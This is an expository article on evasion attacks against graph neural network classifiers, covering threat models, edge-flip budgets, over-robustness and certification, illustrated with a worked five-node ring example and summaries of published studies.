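# Evasion Attacks on Graph Classifiers: Adversarial Graphs, Threat Models and the Search Problem

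## Graphs, graph neural networks and attacks on a trained model

A graph classifier is a trained model that takes a whole graph as input and assigns it one class. For example, it might take a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and predict whether it stops HIV from replicating. An evasion attack changes the input graph while the model's parameters stay the same. The attacker adds or deletes a few edges, and the prediction switches. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, but an attacker can shift every pixel of an image by a barely visible amount. An edge is either present or absent, so an attack on a graph's structure is a choice among discrete alternatives, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

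The first attacks on graph neural networks appeared in 2018, in two papers written in parallel. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, attacked models that classify whole graphs as well as models that classify single nodes. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, attacked only single-node classification, and most later work has done the same. A survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, tabulates fourteen representative attacks, only two of which cover whole graphs. *PEANUT* (2026), an attack paper, describes the same imbalance.

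### Graphs, features and the adjacency matrix

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Edges have no direction in an undirected graph, such as a molecule with chemical bonds as edges, while in a directed graph each edge has a start and an end, like a citation from one paper to another. Nodes can also carry features, which are lists of numbers that describe them and might encode, for example, an atom's chemical element. The feature matrix **X** contains one node's list in each row.

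The adjacency matrix **A** records the edges. (It is in bold here because the example below also has a class called A.) For a graph with N nodes it has N rows and N columns, and the entry **A**[u,v] is 1 if there is an edge from node u to node v and 0 if there is none. For five undirected nodes in a ring, where node 1 neighbours node 2, node 2 neighbours node 3, and so on until node 5 closes the circle with node 1, the matrix is:

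```
        1  2  3  4  5
   1    0  1  0  0  1
   2    1  0  1  0  0
   3    0  1  0  1  0
   4    0  0  1  0  1
   5    1  0  0  1  0
```

Each row adds up to 2, the degree of every node in the ring. The matrix is symmetric because the edges have no direction. An edge flip, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one, therefore changes two mirrored entries.

### One layer of message passing

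Most of the classifiers that researchers attack are graph neural networks, most of which use message passing. The network keeps a vector for every node, starting with the node's features, and each layer replaces every vector with a new one that depends on the node's neighbours. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as an aggregation followed by an update. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) gives a concrete version, which updates the vector of a node v as follows.

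1. Aggregate: collect the current vectors of v's neighbours and reduce them to a single vector, by taking their sum, their mean or their maximum.
2. Combine: multiply that vector by a weight matrix W, multiply v's own current vector by another weight matrix U, and add the two results together with a constant vector b, the bias.
3. Apply ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the other numbers as they are.

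With sum aggregation, and with h(v) for the current vector of node v, the layer is

new h(v) = ReLU( U·h(v) + W·Σ h(u) + b ), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v.

Training sets the values of U, W and b, which are the same for every node within a layer. An evasion attack does not change them.

The sum can also run over all nodes in the graph if each term is multiplied by the matching entry of the adjacency matrix: Σ **A**[u,v]·h(u). The entry is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, write the layer this way because the edges are unknowns in their problem. This form also shows how an edge flip affects the calculation. Flipping the edge between u and v switches u's contribution to v on or off and, in an undirected graph, v's contribution to u as well. Both nodes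 then have different vectors, which they pass to their neighbours in the next layer. After L layers the effect can reach nodes L − 1 steps away from the flipped edge.

### Pooling, class scores and the margin

Message passing produces one vector per node, but a graph classifier must make one prediction for the whole graph. Pooling therefore merges all the node vectors into one, usually by adding or averaging them. In the version that Lu and colleagues define, a final linear layer multiplies the pooled vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

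The margin is the score of the original class, the one the classifier predicts for the unmodified graph, minus the highest score of any other class. It starts out positive. If a change to the graph makes it negative, another class now has a higher score and the prediction has changed. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use the true class instead of the predicted class, which gives the same margin whenever the original prediction is correct. A margin of exactly 0 is a tie. Hojny and colleagues require a strictly positive margin to call a prediction robust, while Lu and colleagues count a tie in the original class's favour.

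### The five-node ring

The example from here on is a classifier, small enough to work through by hand, that decides whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. The five-node ring is not bipartite. If node 1 goes in the left group, then node 2 must go right, node 3 left, node 4 right and node 5 left. But nodes 5 and 1 are neighbours, so they can't both be on the left. Starting on the right only swaps the two sides, so no valid split exists.

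Every node has a single feature, equal to 1. The classifier has one layer with sum aggregation, in which U = 0, W = 1 and b = −2. Each neighbour contributes 1 to the sum, so the sum equals the node's degree, and each node's output is ReLU(degree − 2). Pooling adds these five numbers to give s. Class A, "not bipartite", always scores 2.5, and class B, "bipartite", scores s.

This rule is a poor test of whether a graph is bipartite, because it counts surplus edges, which have little to do with the question. In the four-node ring every degree is 2, so s = 0 and the rule predicts class A, which is wrong because the ring is bipartite. Every degree is also 2 in the five-node ring, so again s = 0 and the rule predicts class A, but this time the prediction is correct. Class A scores 2.5 and the other class scores 0, so the margin is 2.5.

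Now add a chord, an edge between two nodes that are not next to each other on the ring, say nodes 1 and 3.

| Node | Degree in the ring | ReLU(degree − 2) | Degree with chord 1–3 | ReLU(degree − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum s | | 0 | | 2 |

The chord raises two degrees from 2 to 3, and each of those nodes now contributes 1. So s = 2, and the margin falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The prediction is still class A, which is still correct because the ring's five edges remain and rule out a split. Adding any single one of the ring's five possible chords has the same effect, since each joins two nodes of degree 2. Ties cannot occur in this example because s is always a whole number, so the margin 2.5 − s is never zero.

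### Whole graphs and single nodes

A node classifier uses the same message-passing layers but skips the pooling and predicts each node's class from that node's final vector. Its data set is typically one large graph, such as a citation network, in which some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the rest. Whole-graph classification usually uses many separate graphs, each with its own label, and the test graphs play no part in training.

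Results for one task therefore do not automatically carry over to the other. A node classifier with L layers uses only information within L steps of the node it is classifying, so an attacker who can only delete edges can ignore the rest of the graph. In graph classification, the attacker cannot rule out any part of the graph this way, because pooling feeds every node's vector into the final score. Some attacks on node classifiers cannot be used on graph classifiers at all. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, give the example of DICE, a simple method that deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. DICE cannot be applied to whole-graph classification because the individual nodes have no class labels.

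### Evasion and poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at deployment, after the model has finished training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, their labels or the model itself during training, so that training produces a faulty model. In the ring example, a poisoner might add mislabelled graphs to the training set until the constant score of class A is 1.5 instead of 2.5. The model would then assign the ring with one chord to class B, since s = 2 exceeds 1.5. An evasion attacker cannot change the 2.5 and has to look for a different graph.

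Jin and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning with one formula, written for node classification. The attacker looks for a changed graph Ĝ that does the most damage to the predictions of a model with parameters θ\*, which are learned from a graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ is Ĝ. Poisoning is usually harder to compute, because each candidate change affects the outcome of training as well as the prediction.

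Evasion and poisoning can be hard to separate when the targets are single nodes. Zügner and colleagues point out that the test nodes belong to the graph on which the model trains, so anyone who alters their surroundings also alters the training data. They regard a fixed model as unrealistic in that setting and test their attack on retrained models too. Retraining made a modest difference when Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on a standard graph neural network for Cora, a citation network, allowing one change per target node. All seven caused more errors when the model trained on the altered graph. The method of Zügner and colleagues, for instance, caused errors on 29.6% of target nodes under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. When a model classifies whole graphs, the graph under attack is usually new to it, so changing that graph does not alter the training set.

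### What the attacker can learn about the classifier

Evasion attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. The usual labels are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but papers define them differently. NIST uses grey-box for anything between full and minimal knowledge, whereas Ngo and colleagues reserve it for an attacker who has the training data and labels and can train a stand-in model on them. Classifying attacks by what the attacker can get from the target model itself is more precise, and gives four main cases.

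A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, and can compute anything the model computes, including gradients. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test against the worst case. In the ring example, a white-box attacker can see the rule ReLU(degree − 2) and the constant 2.5, and work out the effect of any chord without submitting a graph.

With score queries, the attacker submits graphs and receives a score or probability for each class, but cannot see inside the classifier. Wan and colleagues attack whole-graph classifiers this way and try to limit the number of queries, because queries cost money and may give the attacker away. Probabilities are as informative to the attacker as raw scores. Classifiers commonly compute them with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total of the exponentials, so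 the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. Softmax gives class A a probability of about 92% for the plain ring and about 62% with one chord, so the attacker can tell that the chord helped and by how much.

Label-only queries return only the predicted class. NIST calls this setting "decision-based", and Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2023) call it "hard label" in *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*. Their attack inserts new nodes into a graph, and they evaluate it on three data sets of whole graphs. An attacker learns much less from label-only queries. One who queries the ring before and after adding the chord gets class A both times, and cannot tell a useful change from a useless one until the prediction switches.

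An attacker may also have no access to the target at all. In *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on single-node classification, the attacker sees no parameters, gradients, scores or labels from the target, and may not use its outputs even to tune the attack or to pick the best of several attempts. The attacker still has some knowledge of the data, since it knows the true label of the node under attack and can see the node's immediate surroundings. Dai and colleagues study a slightly milder restriction, in which the attacker may query the classifier on some graphs but has to attack others without querying it on them. Attackers without access usually rely on transfer. They train a substitute model, attack it using full knowledge of that model, and submit the resulting graph to the real target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

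## What makes a changed graph adversarial

Adding one chord to the five-node ring changed neither the prediction nor the true class, so the attacker gained nothing. A changed graph counts as adversarial only if it meets four conditions. Let f(G) be the class that the classifier predicts for a graph G, f\*(G) the true class of G, and T(G) the set of graphs that the attacker may put in G's place. A graph G̃ is adversarial if:

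1. f(G) = f\*(G), so the classifier gets the original graph right;
2. G̃ is in T(G), so the new graph is admissible;
3. f(G̃) ≠ f(G), so the prediction changes;
4. f\*(G̃) = f\*(G), so the true class does not change.

Condition 1 separates attacks from ordinary errors. If the classifier is already wrong about G, the attacker has nothing to do, and the mistake already lowers the test accuracy. Without condition 2, the attacker could swap a molecule for any misclassified molecule of the same class, and every imperfect classifier would fail. Conditions 3 and 4 together ensure that the new prediction is a mistake.

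Condition 4 is the hardest to check, because the attacker created G̃ and no data set contains its label. Some formal definitions leave the condition out. Lu and colleagues, for instance, call a graph classifier robust for a graph if it predicts the same class for every admissible graph. A classifier can fail that test by correctly changing its prediction when the true class has changed.

### The equivalence indicator

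Dai and colleagues include condition 4 in their definition of an attack. Their attacker looks for a graph G̃ that the classifier does not assign to the true class of the original graph G, with the constraint that an equivalence indicator equals 1. The indicator, which they define in two ways, is 1 if G and G̃ mean the same thing for the task and 0 if they don't.

With "explicit semantics", the indicator is 1 exactly when f\*(G) = f\*(G̃), where f\* is a gold-standard classifier, a procedure that returns the true class of any graph. This is the same as condition 4, but it can only be used for tasks where such a procedure exists. Dai and colleagues use it for whole graphs in an experiment on counting connected components, where traversing the graph gives the answer.

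With "small modifications", the indicator is 1 if G and G̃ differ in fewer than m edges and every edge of G̃ joins two nodes that were at most b steps apart in G. The distance limit restricts only added edges, because any edge that remains after a deletion was already in G. Dai and colleagues give the example of a friendship network, where it would look suspicious to add or drop many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with no friends in common.

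This version leaves out the true class and assumes that a few local edits never change it. Dai and colleagues rely on this assumption for single nodes and delete only one edge, within two steps of the target node. Changing two edges would have lowered the classifier's accuracy to 60% or less, but Dai and colleagues warn that nodes in these graphs have few neighbours, so deleting two or more edges could change a node's true label. For whole graphs, deleting even one edge can break the assumption. If the class is the number of connected components, deleting an edge that alone joins two halves of a graph changes the class, yet the small-modifications test allows it for m = 2 and any b.

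### The ring at budgets 1 and 2

The ring classifier predicts class A, "not bipartite", when s, the sum of ReLU(degree − 2) over the nodes, is below 2.5. Deleting one edge of the ring leaves a path of five nodes, which is bipartite because its nodes can alternate between left and right. No node in the path has a degree above 2, so s is still 0 and the classifier still predicts A, which is now wrong.

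Adding two chords has the opposite effect. If they share a node, that node has degree 4 and contributes 2, and the chords' other ends contribute 1 each. If they don't share a node, four nodes have degree 3 and contribute 1 each. Either way s = 4, the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and the prediction switches to B, "bipartite". The graph still contains the ring's five edges, so it is still not bipartite. All four conditions hold, so the graph is adversarial.

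Five nodes form ten pairs, so one edge flip can produce 10 different graphs and two flips can produce another 45.

| Edit | Graphs | True class | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one edge | 5 | bipartite | not bipartite | wrong, prediction unchanged |
| Add one chord | 5 | not bipartite | not bipartite | correct |
| Delete two edges | 10 | bipartite | not bipartite | wrong, prediction unchanged |
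| Delete one edge, add a chord that closes a four-node ring | 10 | bipartite | not bipartite | wrong, prediction unchanged |
| Delete one edge, add a chord that closes a triangle | 15 | not bipartite | not bipartite | correct |
| Add two chords | 10 | not bipartite | bipartite | adversarial |

No single flip changes the prediction, so the classifier counts as robust at a global budget of 1, and its robustness radius is 1. Yet it misclassifies five of the ten graphs that one flip can produce. At a budget of 2, it misclassifies 35 of the 55 changed graphs, and an attacker who looks only for changed predictions would find 10 of those 35.

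A perfect classifier would look worse by this measure. It would correctly switch its prediction to "bipartite" as soon as someone deleted an edge, so its robustness radius would be 0. A larger radius is an advantage only if the true class stays the same for every graph within it.

### Over-robustness

The 25 graphs in the table that the classifier gets wrong without changing its prediction are cases of over-robustness. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues introduced this term to graph learning in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023). A classifier is over-robust when it classifies the original graph correctly but keeps the same prediction on an admissible graph whose true class has changed. Researchers had already described the same failure in image classifiers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports such errors in models trained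 to be robust to small perturbations, within the range of perturbations that the training covered. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance as complementary failures.

Gosch and colleagues study single nodes rather than whole graphs. To tell when a node's true class has changed, they generate artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, in which they set every probability themselves. Each node gets one of two classes with equal probability, and its features come from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they aren't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node has about four neighbours on average, three of them from its own class.

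Because these probabilities are known, Gosch and colleagues can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given its features and edges. The Bayes classifier always picks the more likely class, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. They use it as their reference classifier, f\*. How much the edges matter depends on K, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. At K = 1, the Bayes classifier classifies 68.4% of nodes correctly from features alone and 91.7% from features and edges.

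They then connected each test node to several nodes of the other class and checked whether the reference class changed. At K = 1, one new edge changed it for 9.1% of nodes, two for 25.7% and three for 46.8%. Adding two more edges than the node originally had neighbours changed it for 99.4%. At K = 5, where the features alone almost determine the class, the same budget changed it for only 9.1%. So when edges carry much of the information, even a small local budget allows many graphs in which the node has changed class.

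Gosch and colleagues measure how much of a model's measured robustness is over-robustness. They count the edge changes that a prediction withstands, relative to the node's degree, and average this over the test nodes to get R. A second average, R′, counts edge changes only up to the point where the reference class changes. The over-robust share is 1 − R′/R. For a graph convolutional network, a standard message-passing model, the share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 with a budget equal to the node's degree. It fell to 20.9% when they combined the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges.

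The size of the effect depends on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which connects the target to the other-class nodes with the most similar features. Under Nettack, the stronger attack by Zügner and colleagues, the same network's share was 11.4%, because its predictions changed sooner and less of its robustness was excess. The ceiling for this share is set by a network that ignores edges, since its prediction never changes however many edges the attacker adds. At K = 0.1, that network's over-robust share under the weak attack was 43%. All the graph neural networks in the study came close to the ceiling.

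These figures also depend on the reference classifier, which returns the more likely class, not necessarily the actual one. *AHSG* (2024), an attack on single-node classification, uses a reference classifier of this kind to check whether its edits preserve meaning. That classifier correctly classified 92.4% of nodes in the unmodified graphs. Real graphs have no known probabilities, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness on them directly. They found that in Cora-ML, a citation network, the median node with a single neighbour kept its predicted class through more than ten edge changes. They conjecture that the most robust predictions there are over-robust, which is plausible for a node that began with one edge.

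Condition 4 also bears on whether a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust, a trade-off researchers have reported for many learning tasks. Gosch and colleagues prove that no such trade-off exists for classifying a newly added node, if robustness means having neither adversarial nor over-robust graphs. A classifier that always agrees with the reference classifier changes its prediction exactly when the reference class changes. The Bayes classifier is therefore as accurate and as robust as possible. The theorem does not guarantee that a graph neural network can represent the Bayes classifier or that training would find it.

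### Tasks with a computable answer

For some whole-graph tasks, the true answer for a changed graph can be calculated exactly. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, study models that count how often a small pattern, such as a triangle, occurs in a graph. The output is a number instead of a class, so they adapt the definition. With C(G) for the true count and |f(G) − C(G)| for the error, an admissible graph G̃ is adversarial if:

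1. f(G), rounded to the nearest whole number, equals C(G);
2. f(G̃), rounded in the same way, differs from C(G̃);
3. the error on G̃ exceeds the error on G by more than δ times the error on G.

The third condition excludes changes that alter the rounded answer but barely increase the error. Suppose the true count is 5 before and after a flip, and the output moves from 5.45 to 5.55. The rounded answer changes from 5 to 6, but the error grows only from 0.45 to 0.55. Campi and colleagues set δ = 1, so the error must more than double.

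Their second condition compares the new output with the new count, so it allows the true answer to change and covers errors that the four-condition definition misses. With three or more classes, for example, an edit could change the true class from 1 to 2 and the prediction from 1 to 3. The prediction would then be wrong, but the graph would be neither adversarial under the four conditions nor over-robust.

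Updating the count takes little computation, because flipping an edge can only affect copies of the pattern that contain both of its end nodes. If no two nodes of the pattern are more than d steps apart, all those copies lie within d steps of either end node. Campi and colleagues count the pattern in that neighbourhood before and after the flip and add the difference to the old total.

They also define two narrower sets of edits, one that keeps the count the same and one that keeps the same copies of the pattern. Their test graphs have 30 nodes, so there are 435 possible single flips. By their estimate, about 205 of these leave the number of triangles unchanged on average, and about 89 leave the number of four-node rings unchanged, so most single flips change the correct count. A typical classification task would be less fragile, though, because a class label is much less sensitive than an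 exact count.

Some adversarial graphs remain when edits must preserve the correct answer, but there are fewer of them. Campi and colleagues attacked I²-GNN, an architecture that can in theory count any four-node pattern, with budgets from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. They summarise success across budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every attack worked at the smallest budget. For four-node rings, the score was 0.88 with unrestricted edits, 0.76 with edits that preserved the count and 0.66 with edits that preserved the rings themselves. For triangles, it was 0.20 with unrestricted edits and 0 with either restriction. The zeros mean that the search found no adversarial graphs, but it was not exhaustive, so some may still exist.

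Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid recounting by choosing edits with a provable effect on the answer, which they call sound. One of their tasks is satisfiability, deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. An example is (v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃). Each bracket is a clause, each entry in it is a literal, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal. NeuroSAT, the solver under attack, represents the formula as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal, and an edge wherever a literal occurs in a clause. Predicting whether the formula is satisfiable is then whole-graph classification, and adding a literal to a clause or removing one flips an edge.

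Setting v₁ to true satisfies the example. An attacker who knows this can delete v₂, "not v₃" and v₃, and the formula remains satisfiable because v₁ is still in both clauses. In general, the attacker may add and remove literals in a satisfiable formula as long as every clause keeps a literal that is true under a known solution. In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, since deleting a literal never makes a clause easier to satisfy. The attacker may also add or alter clauses if some unsatisfiable group of clauses stays intact.

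Editing up to 5% of the literals in this way reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas to below 20%, and editing 0.2% was enough to push it below 50%. Random edits of the same size had little effect. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, but deleting literals still caused wrong answers in about 30% of cases. The edits provably leave the true answer unchanged, so each of these failures is a real error.

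The other task is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through all nodes of a graph whose edges have lengths. Here the edit changes the answer in a predictable way. The attacker adds a node Z. Putting Z between two nodes A and B lengthens the route by ω(A,Z) + ω(B,Z) − ω(A,B), where ω is the length of the edge between two nodes. Suppose this detour is strictly smaller for P and Q, which are neighbours on the old optimal route, than for any other pair. Then the new optimal route is the old one with Z between P and Q. This is because removing Z from any route that includes it leaves a route at least as long as the old optimum, and the detour through Z was at least as long as the one between P and Q.

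Geisler and colleagues added five such nodes and tested a classifier that predicts whether a graph has a route below a given length. When such a route existed, the attack made the classifier predict in most cases that it did not. Newer solvers have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a 7.09% gap in solution quality for a neural solver on instances of a two-objective knapsack problem designed to be hard for it.

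Any number of sound edits produces a valid problem with a known answer, so the budget is no longer needed to preserve the true class. Geisler and colleagues instead use it to control how far the test problems move from the training data.

### Whether a flip budget preserves meaning

For most graph data, no counting algorithm or proof gives the true class. Researchers who work with molecules, proteins or social networks usually limit the number of edge flips and assume that the class stays the same. The objection to this is that the number of flips is a poor guide to whether the class has changed.

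Chemistry has good evidence for this at the level of whole graphs. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* defines an activity cliff as a pair of structurally similar molecules that differ greatly in biological activity. Replacing a single atom can make a molecule bind to its target ten to a thousand times more or less strongly, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* This replacement changes a node's features rather than an edge, but deleting a bond is hardly a smaller change. *Activity Cliff-Informed Contrastive Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* describes the problem as particularly serious for graph neural networks, which give similar structures similar vectors. If a classifier then assigns both molecules to the same class when only one is active, it makes the same error as an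 over-robust classifier.

Experiments often allow far more than one edit. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) lets the attacker change up to 30% of each graph's edges, on protein and social-network data. Under that budget, the five-node ring could lose one edge, which is enough to make it bipartite. The paper also notes that small changes to the contacts within a protein can influence predictions of its biological properties.

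One proposed remedy is to require that the changed graph also has similar overall statistics. Zügner and colleagues, for example, restrict their attack to graphs whose degree distribution passes a statistical test. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by swapping the ends of two edges, which leaves every node's degree the same. A single swap can change a graph's true class. A ring of six nodes, for instance, is bipartite, but replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 3–1 and 6–4 keeps every node at degree 2 and produces two separate triangles, which are not bipartite.

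Statistical tests are also weak at detecting attacks. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four such tests on Cora, for single-node classification. They generated four times as many candidate edges as the attack needed and picked the ones that disturbed each statistic least. This reduced the measured noticeability by 64% to 100% and made the attack at most 2 percentage points less effective. None of the tests flagged such an attack as statistically significant until it had changed more than 10% of the edges.

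Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, accept that unnoticeability is a proxy for an unchanged label, but keep a plain flip budget. They argue that the degree distribution is only one arbitrary property of a graph, with an unclear relationship to individual node labels, and that preserving it barely hinders attacks. A plain budget also keeps their results comparable with earlier work. These are good reasons not to add the degree test, but they don't show that the budget preserves labels. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) likewise avoids extra constraints, arguing that unnoticeability has no absolute definition and should depend on what the defender can observe. That may be the right standard for detecting an attack, but an edit the defender doesn't notice can still change the true class.

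The best defence of flip budgets comes from Gosch and colleagues themselves. In their artificial graphs, the budgets that admit many graphs whose true class has changed also admit truly adversarial ones. Conventional robustness and robustness that accounts for the true class ranked the models in the same order under strong attacks, but the order could change considerably under weak ones. For classifying single nodes, then, a flip budget can show which of two models is more robust even if it overstates how robust each one is. They did not test whether this also holds for classifying whole graphs.

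Another response is to limit which edits the attacker can make instead of how many. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (2024) considers whole graphs in which some subgraph explains the label, and allows only changes that leave that subgraph intact. In the ring example, the five original edges explain why the graph is not bipartite, so the attacker could add any number of chords but delete nothing. This rule would still admit all ten adversarial graphs at budget 2 and would exclude all 25 over-robust ones. For most real data, however, someone would first have to identify the subgraph that determines the label, and a mistake would allow edits that change the label.

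## Threat models built from edge changes and other edits

The threat model T is a set-valued map that takes each graph G to T(G), the set of graphs that the attacker may put in place of G. A typical rule is "every graph within two edge flips of G", which applies to any graph the classifier might receive.

The original graph normally belongs to T(G), since the attacker may choose to change nothing. A larger budget also gives a larger set, because every graph within one flip of G is also within two. An attack that works at one budget therefore works at every larger one. The robustness radius depends on this nesting. The five-node ring has a radius of 1, so an attacker can change its prediction at every budget from 2 upwards. The rule "exactly two flips" has neither property, since its set leaves out the original graph and every graph one flip away.

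Extra constraints remove graphs from T(G), whereas a larger budget adds them, so extra constraints can make a classifier look more robust but never less. A certificate for a large set therefore covers every smaller set inside it, and an adversarial graph from a small set is also adversarial in any larger set that contains it. Neither inference works in reverse, because the small set may exclude an adversarial graph found in the large one, and a certificate for the small set does not cover the rest of the large one.

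Every claim about robustness is therefore relative to T. Deleting any number of edges leaves the ring classifier's prediction unchanged, because deletions cannot raise a degree above 2, but adding two chords changes it. Wan and colleagues accordingly test their attack on whole-graph classifiers under several constraints and modes of attack. Even for a fixed T, a failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) point out in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that failing to find an attack does not imply robustness, since the search may have missed an adversarial graph.

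### Fragile edges, global budget and local budget

In the standard threat model for edge changes, the attacker cannot change the nodes or their features. Lu and colleagues define this model with three constraints. Let E be the set of edges in the original graph and E′ the set in the changed graph.

The fragile edges, F, determine where the attacker can act. Despite the name, F contains node pairs, some of which may have no edge yet. The constraint is

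E \ F ⊆ E′ ⊆ E ∪ F,

where E \ F stands for the edges in E that are not in F. The left half keeps every original edge outside F, and the right half allows new edges only between pairs in F. Setting F = E gives a deletion-only attack, since every existing edge is fragile and no other pair is. If F contains every pair of different nodes, the attacker can add and delete edges anywhere. F can also encode local knowledge. If the attacker cannot touch the edge between nodes 1 and 2, that pair stays out of F.

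The global budget, Δ, limits the total number of flips:

|E \ E′| + |E′ \ E| ≤ Δ.

The first term counts deleted edges and the second counts added ones, so a deletion costs as much as an addition.

The local budget, δ, is the maximum number of neighbours that any node can lose and gain in total. Without it, an attacker with a global budget of 3 could cut a node with three neighbours off from the rest of the graph. A local budget at least as large as the global one has no effect. In the directed graphs of Lu and colleagues' main definition, only incoming edges count, so each flip counts towards the local budget of one node. In an undirected graph, it counts towards the budgets of both nodes it joins or separates. A local budget therefore also limits the total number of flips. With δ = 1, the ring allows at most two, because three would need six different end nodes.

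The table applies these constraints to the ring at a global budget of 2.

| Fragile edges and local budget | Changed graphs | Adversarial | Wrong, prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five ring edges (deletion only) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| The five chords (addition only) | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| All ten pairs | 55 | 10 | 25 |
| All ten pairs, with δ = 1 | 25 | 5 | 10 |

Under the deletion-only model, the classifier never changes its prediction, so it counts as fully robust even though it is wrong about all 15 graphs. The local budget cuts the number of adversarial graphs from ten to five by excluding those in which the two chords share a node.

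Lu and colleagues allow different sets of edits for different tasks. In their experiments on single nodes, the attacker can only delete edges, and the local budget equals the global one. For whole graphs, they use the data sets MUTAG (small molecules) and ENZYMES (proteins). There the attacker can add or delete an edge between any two nodes, and the budgets (Δ, δ) range from (1, 1) to (5, 5). Robustness rates for single nodes and whole graphs are therefore not comparable, even within the same paper.

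### Undirected graphs and degree-dependent budgets

Hojny and colleagues write the undirected version with adjacency matrices. Let **A**\* be the original matrix, **A** the changed one, Q the global budget and q(v) the local budget of node v. The matrix **A** is admissible if:

1. **A** is symmetric;
2. **A** and **A**\* differ in at most 2Q entries;
3. for every node v, column v of **A** differs from column v of **A**\* in at most q(v) entries.

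The factor of 2 is there because each flip changes two mirrored entries. Only one of those entries lies in column v, so the local constraint has no such factor.

Hojny and colleagues use this set for whole graphs, which in the usual benchmarks are small and undirected. For single nodes they use a directed, deletion-only set, in which no entry may change from 0 to 1 and the global bound is Q. They exclude new edges because the benchmark networks have around 3,000 nodes, and allowing additions would make the set too large to optimise over. A deletion-only certificate is therefore not evidence that real attackers cannot add edges.

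Their local budget for whole graphs depends on a node's degree:

q(v) = max(0, d(v) − d_max + s),

where d(v) is the degree of v, d_max is the highest degree in the graph, and s is a strength parameter that they set to 2, 3 or 4. With s = 2, the best-connected nodes may each take part in two flips, nodes with one neighbour fewer may take part in one, and all other nodes in none. This protects poorly connected nodes, for which a single edge makes up a large part of the neighbourhood.

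In the ring, every node has the maximum degree, so s = 2 allows any two flips. In a star with a hub joined to four outer nodes, the hub has a budget of 2, but each outer node has a budget of max(0, 1 − 4 + 2) = 0. Every pair of nodes includes at least one outer node, so no flip is admissible whatever the global budget. T(G) then contains only the star itself, and any classifier is robust on it. A study that counts robust graphs under this rule may therefore include graphs that the attacker could not change.

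Budgets can also be too large. Hojny and colleagues remark that the changed graph could then be any graph, which makes the problem meaningless. With Δ = 10, δ = 4 and all pairs fragile, every undirected graph on the ring's five nodes is admissible, so only a classifier that gives the same answer for all of them would count as robust. To avoid this, Hojny and colleagues set the global budget to between 1% and 10% of the number of edges. Their set of admissible graphs, like that of Lu and colleagues, is defined by comparing graphs node by node, so a renumbered copy of the ring can count as several flips away although the network is the same.

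### Separate budgets for additions and deletions

A single global budget lets the attacker trade deletions for additions freely. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023), which deals with single-node classification, sets separate limits on added edges, deleted edges, added features and deleted features, where a feature is either present or absent. Each node can also have its own local version of each limit.

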